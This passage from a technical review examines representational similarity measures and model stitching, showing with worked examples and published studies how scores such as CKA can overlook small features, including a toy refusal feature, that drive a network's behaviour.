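| French, harmful | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| French, harmless | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

The first neuron has a large activation that depends only on the language and is the same in both networks. The second neuron has a small activation. In X it is positive for harmful requests, while in Y it is positive for the harmful English request and the harmless French one.

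If the next layer refuses a request whenever the second neuron is positive, X handles all four requests correctly, but Y refuses the harmless French request and answers the harmful French one. No linear rule would work for Y, because no straight line separates its representations of the harmful requests from those of the harmless ones.

To compute the similarity scores, let a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1) and c = (1, −1, −1, 1), so that X = [10a, b] and Y = [10a, c]. Any two of these lists have a dot product of zero, and each has a dot product of 4 with itself.

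- Linear CKA is 0.9999. The only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 400, from the language neurons. XᵀX and YᵀY each have 400 and 4 on the diagonal, so the score is 400²/(400² + 4²).
- SVCCA with a 99% variance cut is 1. The language neuron accounts for 400/404, or 99.01%, of the variance, so the cut discards the second neuron before the comparison begins.
- Mean canonical correlation is 0.5. The language direction has a correlation of 1 and the other direction has a correlation of 0.

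Mutual nearest neighbours with k = 1 also gives a perfect score, because each request's nearest neighbour is the other request in the same language. The Procrustes distance is 0.14, where 0 is a perfect match and 1.41 is the maximum.

CKA is so close to 1 because it squares the variances. If one shared feature carries a share s of the variance in each network, and a single unrelated feature carries the rest, then

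CKA = s²/(s² + (1 − s)²).

When s = 0.8, a fifth of the variance in each network has no counterpart in the other, but CKA is still 0.94. The Procrustes distance, √(2(1 − s)), is 0.63, which makes the mismatch much easier to see.

An activation's size is a poor guide to its importance, because the next layer can multiply a small activation by a large weight. Fine-tuning that changed only the second neuron could therefore alter every refusal in French while barely changing CKA.

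### Small features in trained networks

Training can produce features like this unintentionally. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two unrelated properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy one was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly on held-out lists, using the same kind of linear readout from the last hidden layer.

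*Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), found that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. If the layer contained only these two features, a second network could share the easy one, have something unrelated in place of the hard one, and still score 0.99 on CKA by the formula above.

In the 2024 paper, the researchers also checked that the small feature affects the network's answers. They computed the average difference in activations between inputs with the hard feature and inputs without it, then added or subtracted a multiple of that difference. This reversed the network's answer about the hard feature on every test input. The answers about the easy feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change than reversing the easy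 ones, so an error of a given size in the activations might do more damage to a feature with less variance. They did not test this with compression.

Many summaries of a representation keep only its largest principal components. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the largest two, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four.

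Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. The other part arises because there are several ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by combining "at least one is on" with "not both are on", or by checking for each of the two permitted cases separately. These methods produce different hidden activations, and a network that mixes them spreads the feature over several directions.

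Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks' outputs were perfectly accurate for both. Features that matter only for unusual requests may therefore take up little variance, though these experiments used artificial data.

The imbalance sometimes favours the hard feature. In one experiment, ResNet image classifiers devoted more variance to an object's shape than to its colour, even though they learned colour faster. Small networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) also devoted slightly more variance to the hard feature. So variance is a poor guide to what a network uses, and we can't correct for this by assuming that the hardest features always have the least variance.

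### Networks that look like the wrong partner

These imbalances can make networks that compute different features look alike. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one. The networks that computed both looked very different from those that computed only the hard feature, but very similar to those that computed only the easy one, even though the latter lacked the hard feature entirely.

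Low scores were also misleading. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to each other, even though they gave the same answers. In the 2024 experiments, two networks that each computed two odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. The results were much the same when ordinary distances were replaced with cosine distances, which ignore the length of the activation vectors.

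Lampinen and colleagues point out that the high scores reflected a real similarity, because the networks shared part of their computation. The mistake is to infer that the rest matches too. They add that such partial overlap could explain some of the convergence between separately trained models, which may agree mainly on the easiest features.

In the extreme case, a system may use a feature that leaves no visible trace. Homomorphic encryption, for example, allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it, so every intermediate result looks scrambled to anyone without the key. A system using it could carry out the same steps as an unencrypted one with no obvious similarity between their internal states. Nobody suggests that ordinary networks work this way, but the example shows that matching computation doesn't guarantee matching activations.

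### Deleting components until the score notices

Researchers can also test similarity measures by making changes whose effects they can check. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect behaviour but not to changes that don't.

In one test, researchers deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, which has 768 neurons, one after another, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a deletion as detectable once the reduced representation was further from the original than the representations of two BERT models with different random seeds were from each other.

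| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%. By the time CKA detected the damage, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, and the representation had only about 23 components left.

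Projection-weighted CCA detected the deletions earliest, but it also reacted strongly to differences that may not matter. By this measure, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own network. CKA could distinguish a change of seed from a difference of three layers, and Procrustes could distinguish it from a difference of four or five. Giving more weight to small components makes a measure more sensitive to both small features and noise.

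Ding and colleagues then scored the measures more systematically. In each test, they took the best-performing representation as a reference and checked whether the representations a measure placed furthest from it also differed most from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
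|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Question-answering probe | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and number of deleted components | Film-review probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The HANS row uses McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, which had nearly identical benchmark scores although some relied on a word-matching shortcut. The models' hidden-layer activations on ordinary benchmark sentences gave some indication of how they would behave on sentences designed to expose the shortcut.

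In the last two rows, where pretraining also varied, none of the measures was a good guide to accuracy on unfamiliar sentences. The models' accuracies differed less in these tests than on HANS, so there was less to detect, and differences from two stages of training may be harder to separate. The HANS result is more relevant to comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy, because the two share their pretraining.

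### Moving the score while accuracy stays put

A few inputs can also dominate a similarity score and make it misleading. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving some of the points in one of two identical representations far enough in one direction can bring CKA close to zero.

A single point can drastically change CKA. Suppose two representations contain the same n points, and we move one typical point increasingly far away in the second. CKA then approaches roughly √P/n, where P is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in the original. With 10,000 inputs and 50 directions, that is about 0.0007, although the other 9,999 points haven't moved relative to one another. Conversely, and for the same reason, one extreme input shared by two otherwise unrelated representations can push CKA towards 1.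 Davari and colleagues cite work by Nguyen and co-workers, who traced high similarity among the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs.

The researchers showed the fall in CKA on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the activations for a whole class of images in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell almost to 0, but the same linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly from either set.

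They then retrained the classifier to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% when they made all the layers look similar, and 85.4% when they made them all look dissimilar. They also made the grid of scores between layers form a picture of a Christmas tree or a carrot, and accuracy never fell below 85.3%. In the version with high similarity everywhere, they found that training had moved part of one class far away from the other images, as the theory would suggest.

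These results clearly show that CKA can change greatly while accuracy changes little. They are weaker evidence that behaviour stayed the same, because the paper does not report how many individual answers changed. Ordinary training does not target a particular CKA score, and Davari and colleagues say the problem may never arise in many applications. They advise the most caution with models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as open models downloaded from the internet.

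In a simpler experiment that did not manipulate the scores, the researchers compared a network trained on correct labels with two others, one trained to memorise random labels and one untrained. CKA between the early layers was fairly high in both comparisons, although the filters in those layers looked completely different and were not equally useful for linear probes.

### A benchmark for the measures

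Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, ran the broadest comparison of this kind, covering 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. The benchmark has six tests:

1. Are models with less similar representations further apart in accuracy?
2. Are they further apart in their individual predictions?
3. Can the measure separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or wholly random ones?
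4. Can it separate models that rely to different degrees on a planted shortcut?
5. Can it separate models trained with different amounts of augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training data?
6. Within one network, does similarity fall as layers get further apart?

No measure did well on every type of data. Linear CKA ranked first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity ranked first on images. It is a rarely used measure, related to mutual nearest neighbours, that divides the number of neighbours the two representations share by the number of inputs that are neighbours in either one.

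The table gives results for BERT models trained to classify film reviews. The rows for predictions, accuracy and layers give rank correlations. The other three rows show how well the scores separate the groups, where 1 means perfect separation.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Prediction difference | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.32 |
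| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Shortcut | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

CKA, Procrustes and Jaccard all tracked differences in individual predictions moderately well, but none correlated significantly with differences in accuracy. Accuracy is a poor standard for judging these measures because models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

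The shortcut row matters most for anyone checking whether a model has changed how it reaches its answers. None of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 for these BERT models. Many of the measures separated the groups perfectly on images, so a measure that detects shortcuts in a vision model may not detect them in a language model.

Scores also depended on how the data were prepared. One version of the Procrustes distance first scales both representations to the same overall size, and another does not. On the random-label test, the scaled version scored 0.49 and the unscaled version scored 0.86, so the overall size of the activations evidently carried information about whether a model had memorised its labels.

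The three group tests assume that models trained in the same way have similar representations. Klabunde and colleagues could encourage this similarity but not guarantee it. The tests also cover only the last hidden layer. They are still a better basis for choosing a measure than habit. For language models, the researchers suggest CKA or distance correlation, which compares the distances between inputs in each representation.

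### Language models that agree when they are wrong

*Convergence Without Understanding* examines whether language models with similar representations also reason alike. Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For most comparisons they used a core group of 14 models and recorded the activations at the last token of each problem.

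A problem counted as hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it and easy if at least ten did. Average CKA between models was 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones. Pairs of models that were both wrong had a higher CKA (0.959) than pairs that were both right (0.897), and pairs that gave different answers had a higher CKA than pairs that agreed. If high similarity indicated shared understanding, one would expect CKA to be higher on easy problems and between models that were both right or gave the same answer.

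The pattern held for science and misconceptions, almost vanished for common sense, and reversed for maths, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that maths problems have fewer correct methods, so models that solve them have to work in similar ways. They proposed this explanation only after seeing the results.

Chance agreement could account for much of both scores, because they come from standard CKA on about 200 problems per group, far fewer than the number of neurons in a layer. It could also account for some of the gap between the scores if the activations vary along more directions on hard problems. The nearest-neighbour results are more convincing, since only about 2% of neighbours would match by chance. Models shared 64.5% of their five nearest neighbours on hard problems and 58.4% on easy ones.

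Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models in the same comparison. A score of 0.8 between two language models can therefore result entirely from their shared architecture rather than from anything they learned.

The paper's largest gap in similarity is between stages of processing. Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a linear probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. If these figures are right, models encode a problem in similar ways and then diverge as they produce an answer, so a comparison of middle layers would overstate how much they have in common. But the paper also reports, in a separate analysis, an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The size of the gap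 probably depends heavily on where one divides the layers.

Finally, they tested whether the models use the information they share. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness from its activations was 66% accurate when applied to another model, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. They then removed the directions that the probe relied on and counted how many answers changed. On the problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed, but there were only five such problems, so this was about one answer out of 70. On the 224 easy problems, tested with eight models, 5.5% of answers changed.

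Usama and Chang conclude that the shared information has almost no effect on the answers, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A model doesn't need an internal estimate of whether it will be right in order to answer, so removing that estimate might change little even if the models shared everything else they use. The probe was also barely better than guessing and may have identified the wrong directions. But in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, changing the activations along the easy feature's direction reversed every answer about it. Each shared feature therefore has to be tested separately to find out whether it matters.

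### Where similarity tracks behaviour

Similarity scores still have some use. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images, including silhouettes, faces and flowers. They trained a linear readout on each model's activations and measured how closely the models agreed in their probabilities, in which classes they confused, and in which answers they got right or wrong. They then tested whether pairs of models with similar representations also behaved alike.

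| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear prediction of one model's activations from the other's | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

This is good evidence that overall geometry is related to behaviour, and that Procrustes and CKA are sensible defaults for sorting models into broad groups. CCA did worst here, although it was the most useful warning sign in the example of the four requests. That example had no noise, whereas real layers have many small directions that don't affect behaviour, and CCA gives them as much weight as the large ones.

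The result doesn't carry over easily to a model and its compressed copy. The study compared very different models, some of them untrained. A measure can do well by separating trained from untrained networks and still fail to detect a small change in one network. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully explore finer differences, such as a change in the starting weights.

### Making small features count

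The simplest remedy is to remove large features that the tester already knows about and doesn't want to compare. In the four-request example, we can subtract the average English activations from each English request and the average French activations from each French one. This makes the language neuron zero everywhere and leaves X with b and Y with c, so CKA drops from 0.9999 to 0. Comparing the networks on English requests alone would not help, because b and c are identical on those requests. The inputs have to include every combination of the features that might interact.

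Another option is the partial whitening shape metric from Williams and co-workers, described in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, which lets the tester choose how much small directions count. It mixes the original activations with a version stretched to vary equally in every direction, rotates one network's result to fit the other's, and measures the remaining angle, which is 0° for a perfect match. The mixing weight α ranges from 1 (only the original activations) to 0 (only the stretched version). For the four requests, the angle is 8° with α = 1, 29° with α = 0.1 and 60° with α = 0. Lowering α also amplifies noise, so a tester should report the angle at several values of α.

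Measures based on close neighbours do not always solve this problem, since mutual nearest neighbours gave a perfect score in the same example. They also depend more on which inputs are used. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, a version of CKA that emphasises small distances needed three times as many images as linear CKA to give stable scores.

Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity it captures. That helps when the measures disagree, as CKA and mean canonical correlation do for X and Y, but not when they all give too much weight to the same large features. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that any change of measure alone will solve this problem. They suggest starting from as complete a description of the models' behaviour as possible and then looking for the features behind each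 part of it.

Testers can also make the change they are worried about on purpose and check whether the score reveals it. Someone concerned about refusals could train a probe for harmful requests on the original model, delete the probe's direction from a copy of the activations, and measure how similar the copy is to the original. For network X, deleting the second neuron gives a CKA of 0.99995, so a compressed version of X with a CKA of 0.9999 might have lost that neuron's feature altogether.

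## Stitching one network into another

Similarity scores depend only on the activations, not on what the later layers do with them. That is how a small feature that controls every refusal can disappear while CKA hardly changes. Model stitching brings the later layers into the test by joining the early layers of one network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, and measuring how well the combination works:

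1. Take two trained networks and freeze all their weights.
2. Choose a layer in each. Keep the sender up to its chosen layer and the receiver from the layer after its own.
3. Insert a small trainable layer, the stitch, that turns the sender's activations into an input of the size the receiver expects. It is usually a linear map plus a shift. An image network applies the same map at every position in the picture, and a Transformer applies it at every token.
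4. Train only the stitch, usually on the task itself, for example by minimising classification errors on labelled images.
5. Compare the stitched network's accuracy on new inputs with that of the receiver alone.

The stitching penalty is the drop in accuracy. If the receiver alone scores 93% and the stitched network scores 92%, the penalty is one point, and researchers usually conclude that the two representations are functionally similar.

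### The case for stitching

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method and called the results "Franken-CNNs". Lenc and Vedaldi replaced the early layers of the image classifier AlexNet with layers from other networks. AlexNet's own error rate on ImageNet was 43%. Without a trained stitch, the combined networks got more than 99% of images wrong, since the neurons of separately trained networks don't correspond. With a stitch, the error rates were much lower.

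| Convolutional layers replaced | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on photographs of places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% |

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers encode images in a generic way and that later ones are more specific to the task.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. The stitched networks often performed almost as well as the receiver alone. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found penalties of at most about 3 points for such pairs, whichever layer they stitched. Penalties were at most about 5 points when one network had learned its representation from labelled images and the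 other from unlabelled ones. An untrained sender had a high penalty, especially at later layers, so the low penalties for trained networks weren't due to the stitch alone.

Bansal and colleagues took these results as support for what they call the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representation. The later Platonic Representation Hypothesis is similar.

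Bansal and colleagues also argued that stitching is a better test than CKA. One reason is that CKA counts neurons that the network doesn't use. Suppose a layer has 512 independent neurons with equal variance, and we add 1,000 neurons of pure noise with the same variance. Given plenty of inputs, CKA between the old and new versions is only about 0.58, but a stitch can discard the noise. Stitching can also show that one representation is better than another, while CKA can only show that they differ. When they stitched the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the second network's accuracy improved. Finally, a stitching penalty of 3 points of accuracy is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.9.

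Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself and trained the stitch to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed, so the two measures can diverge widely. The researchers also limited the stitch to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Choosing these directions by training on the task preserved far more accuracy than choosing them to reproduce as much of the receiver's variance as possible, which is further evidence that variance is a poor guide to importance.

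### Stitches that should have failed

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of each network into every block of every other. Each sender layer fitted almost every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, whereas they had expected it to fit only one or two at about the same depth. Activations from near the end of one network could replace activations from near the start of another, although the two should encode an image very differently.

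Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Late layers might keep much more detail about the image than people had assumed, or the stitch might produce activations that don't normally occur in the receiver but still lead to the right answer. To test the second, they measured how far the stitch's output was from the receiver's normal activations, but the results were inconclusive.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that they knew used different information. The images were handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with each digit always on its own colour. The receiver had learned to classify by shape alone and the sender by colour alone. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate on these images than the receiver.

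The sender might still have passed on some information about shape, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a sender on plain patches of colour, with each colour labelled as a digit, and trained and tested the stitch on the same kind of patches. The receiver, trained on greyscale digits, classified digits with 99.0% accuracy. The stitched network was 100% accurate on the patches at every layer, though its input contained no digits.

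Next they drew ten random vectors, one per class, made 6,000 noisy copies of each, and used the copies in place of a sender's activations. The copies also stitched successfully into a digit classifier.

They then repeated the exercise with larger networks. In the table, "stylised" means a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which forces a network to rely on shape. The bird-song network identifies ten species from pictures of their sound frequencies, but its sender was given photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The six middle columns give the stitched network's accuracy at six positions, from earliest to last.

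| Sender and receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise into ImageNet | 5% | 4% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet into bird song | 15% | 19% | 25% | 46% | 76% | 88% | 78% |
| ImageNet into stylised | 58% | 59% | 62% | 65% | 70% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylised into ImageNet | 11% | 11% | 18% | 30% | 45% | 49% | 76% |

In the bird-song experiment, the stitched network beat the receiver only at the last position, where only the receiver's final linear layer remains. A linear stitch followed by a linear layer is also a linear layer, and with ten classes and a wide representation, training can turn it into almost any linear classifier. The 88% therefore shows only that a linear classifier can separate the ten ImageNet classes using the sender's activations, which is unsurprising and unrelated to bird song.

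Accuracy on colour patches also can't be compared directly with accuracy on digits, because the patches are much easier. Smith and colleagues acknowledge departing from the usual procedure here and say they did so to rule out leaked information. Their first experiment casts the most doubt on ordinary practice, because it used the usual procedure and still failed to distinguish a network that classifies by colour from one that classifies by shape.

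### Why the stitch succeeds

The stitch only has to send each class to a region that the receiver already labels correctly. Suppose a sender's average activations are (4, 0) for red patches and (0, 4) for green ones, while a digit classifier's activations are (1, 5) for a typical 0 and (2, −3) for a typical 1. The stitch

S = [0.25 0.5; 1.25 −0.75]

sends (4, 0) to (1, 5) and (0, 4) to (2, −3). To the rest of the receiver, a red patch is now a typical 0. A slightly different red patch at (4.2, 0.1) goes to about (1.1, 5.2), which is close enough to get the same label.

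The same thing works with more classes. If a sender has K clusters of activations, a linear map plus a shift can send their centres to any K points, unless the centres lie in some special arrangement such as three on a line. This requires at least K − 1 neurons, so a layer with hundreds has more than enough for ten classes. The clusters also have to be tight enough to stay inside the right regions after the map. As expected, stitching accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added more noise around their random vectors.

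They also stitched a digit classifier to itself after shifting the labels by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. The stitching succeeded, especially at later layers. It should have failed if stitching worked only by lining up matching content, because the network represents a 7 and an 8 differently.

Accurate classifiers sort their inputs into tight clusters by class, particularly in their last few layers. Untrained networks don't, so tests on them can't rule out this mechanism. A successful stitch between the late layers of two accurate classifiers may therefore show little more than that both are accurate.

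An improvement after stitching doesn't necessarily mean that the sender has a better representation. Smith and colleagues found that the colour network improved the digit network's score and that, at some layers, the digit network improved the colour network's, but the two networks can't each have a better representation than the other.

### Fitting the receiver's activations

The stitch has this freedom because step 4 trains it on the task. The alternative is direct matching, in which the tester gives both networks the same inputs and chooses the stitch that brings the sender's activations as close as possible to the receiver's. This needs no labels, and for a linear stitch the best fit can be computed exactly. The tester runs the receiver's later layers only afterward, to measure accuracy.

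Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two approaches on a basic requirement, that each layer should be most similar to itself. They trained ten copies each of a ResNet and a small vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and stitched every pair of layers within each network. They then did the same between copies, where the best match should be the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often each approach chose the right layer.

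| | Same network, ResNet | Same network, Transformer | Other copy, ResNet | Other copy, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitch trained on the task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch fitted to activations | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

Guessing would be right about 12% of the time for the ResNet and 8% for the Transformer. In the Transformer, training on the task usually made a layer look more similar to some other layer than to itself. No method did well between copies of the Transformer, which may be partly due to the requirement itself, since neighbouring layers of a Transformer may not have distinct roles.

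Balogh and Jelasity also answered the question Hernandez and colleagues had left open, at least for these networks. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from abnormal ones. The detector could usually separate the output of a task-trained stitch from normal activations almost perfectly. This sometimes happened even when they stitched a layer to itself and began with a stitch that changed nothing. Training had moved the activations away from a perfect match, which was possible because the receiver also scored well on other activations. Whenever direct matching gave a high similarity score, the activations stayed normal.

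Direct matching penalises a mismatch equally whether or not it lies in a direction that affects the later layers. In the experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues, it led to very poor accuracy at several layers where a task-trained stitch did well. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite problem when joining large vision models with different training data and objectives. Stitches near the input matched the receiver's activations closely, but the later layers amplified the small remaining errors, so the final activations were much further off.

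A compromise is to train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's activations after the join. Mai and colleagues matched the receiver's final activations, which greatly reduced the error there and matched the activations at the join about as well as direct matching did. They also trained stitches on 1.1 million general images without labels. On satellite photographs and pictures of animal species, these stitches did about as well as ones trained on those pictures. They can't have learned to assign each species to a convenient region, because they never had the species labels. Their success is therefore better evidence of a general correspondence. However, Mai and colleagues tested them only near the end of the networks and trained a new linear classifier on top.

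### How much the stitch can do

As with similarity measures, allowing more kinds of transformation makes a match easier to find, and a large enough nonlinear stitch could solve the task by itself. When Bansal and colleagues trained all the receiver's later layers along with the stitch, the test could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

The kind of stitch can make a large difference to accuracy. Mai and colleagues stitched layer 2 of DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, into SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text, and tested the result on satellite photographs. Accuracy was 26.1% with a linear stitch and 51.7% with a small two-layer network. Anyone reporting a successful stitch therefore has to specify which kind they used.

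Even a simple stitch adds some trained capacity, so Mai and colleagues recommend inserting the same kind of stitch into each model on its own, training it in the same way, and using the result as the baseline instead of the receiver alone. With the stitch after layer 22 of 24, these controls scored 69.9% for DINOv2 and 68.9% for SigLIP2, while the stitched combinations scored 71.8% and 72.2%. They conclude that stitching combined the strengths of the two models. The control rules out extra capacity as the whole explanation for the gain, but it doesn't show that the models use the same information. If their strengths are complementary, they presumably don't.

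### Inputs that look the same to the sender

None of these choices reliably separates a network that reads colour from one that reads shape if the two cues always occur together. To separate them, the tester needs inputs on which the networks would react differently. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, generate such inputs from the sender itself:

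1. For each training image, start with random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations at the stitching layer are almost the same as for the real image.
2. Train the stitch on these artificial images, so that the stitched network reproduces the receiver's own response to them.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images and measure how closely its output probabilities agree with the receiver's.

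The sender represents an artificial image and its original the same way. If the receiver does too, step 2 gives nearly the same stitch as ordinary training would. But if the sender responds only to colour, its artificial version of a 7 on a red background has to be red but needn't contain a 7. A receiver that responds to shape will then respond differently than it would to a 7, and the stitch learns the wrong map. The method works only if the training targets come from the receiver, because using the true labels would leave the receiver's response to the artificial images out of the comparison.

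Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into one receiver, a CIFAR-10 classifier. The senders were the classifier itself, a copy with a different seed, a network that had learned its representation without labels, and a network trained on images in which a coloured pixel indicated the class. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiver at late layers, whether the researchers trained the stitching layer on labels, on the receiver's outputs or on its activations. With the artificial images, agreement for the coloured-pixel network quickly fell to chance.

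Ordinary stitches also learned to use coloured pixels that were in the stitch's training data but not in either network's. The new method nearly eliminated this in most cases. It also revealed differences between ordinary classifiers and ones trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. Earlier stitching work had found the two kinds similar.

The method is promising, but it isn't clear how high a score should count as a match. Agreement also fell somewhat for the copy with a different seed, so a tester would need such a copy as a reference. The artificial images may look nothing like what users would send, so some of the differences they reveal may never matter in practice. Athanasiadis and colleagues have tested only image classifiers, and they acknowledge that nobody knows the true similarity of the networks they compared.

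### Stitching in both directions

A single successful stitch can't establish a match, because similarity goes both ways and stitching doesn't. Almudévar and Ortega make this precise by showing what the loss of a stitched network measures. Let Z₁ be the sender's representation, Z₂ the receiver's, Y the right answer and h the receiver's later layers. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Then

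I(Z₂ → Y | Z₁) = max(0, lowest loss of h with a stitch from Z₁ − loss of h on Z₂).

The left-hand side is the usable conditional information, the amount that Z₂ would add to the prediction of Y for someone who already has Z₁ and can use only h and the permitted stitches. If the receiver alone has a loss of 0.30 and the best stitched network has 0.42, the receiver's representation has 0.12 units of usable information that no permitted stitch can recover from the sender's. If the difference is zero, the sender supplies everything the receiver needs for this task.

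The sender may still have information that the receiver lacks. For example, the earlier of two consecutive layers in a network can always stand in for the later one, because the network's own transformation from one to the other is a suitable map. The later layer may not be able to stand in for the earlier one, because that transformation may have discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions, divide each stitched accuracy by the receiver's own, and report the lower ratio. If stitching A into B gives 92% where B alone has 93%, and stitching B into A gives 60% where A alone has 90%, the score is 0.67. In their experiments on image classifiers, many pairs had nearly equal ratios in the two directions, but many others had very different ones.

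Requiring a high score in both directions would reject most of the distant matches that Hernandez and colleagues found, since late layers fitted into early positions but early layers did not fit into late ones. It would not solve the problem of colour and shape. When every digit has its own colour, either cue determines the label, so each representation has all the usable information about the label and the score can be high in both directions. Those scores correctly indicate a match on the label, but not how each network arrives at it. A finer task would help, because a match on a coarse task doesn't guarantee a match on a finer one.

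Predicting the next token requires much finer distinctions than sorting pictures into ten classes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined small and large language models from the same family in both directions, using linear stitches fitted to the activations (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*). The table gives the loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

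| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues take this as support for a weak form of universality, in which models trained on the same data share many features. They add that the weaker model limits how well the combined model performs. The small GPT-2 stitched into the medium one fits this account, since it did almost exactly as well as the small model alone, but the small Gemma stitched into the large one did worse than either model. Its loss was 0.92 higher than the large model's, so the typical probability of the right token was lower by a factor of about 2.5. These models share a good deal, but they are far from interchangeable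 at the layers tested. Training the stitches on the task would probably have narrowed the gap, but with the drawbacks already described.

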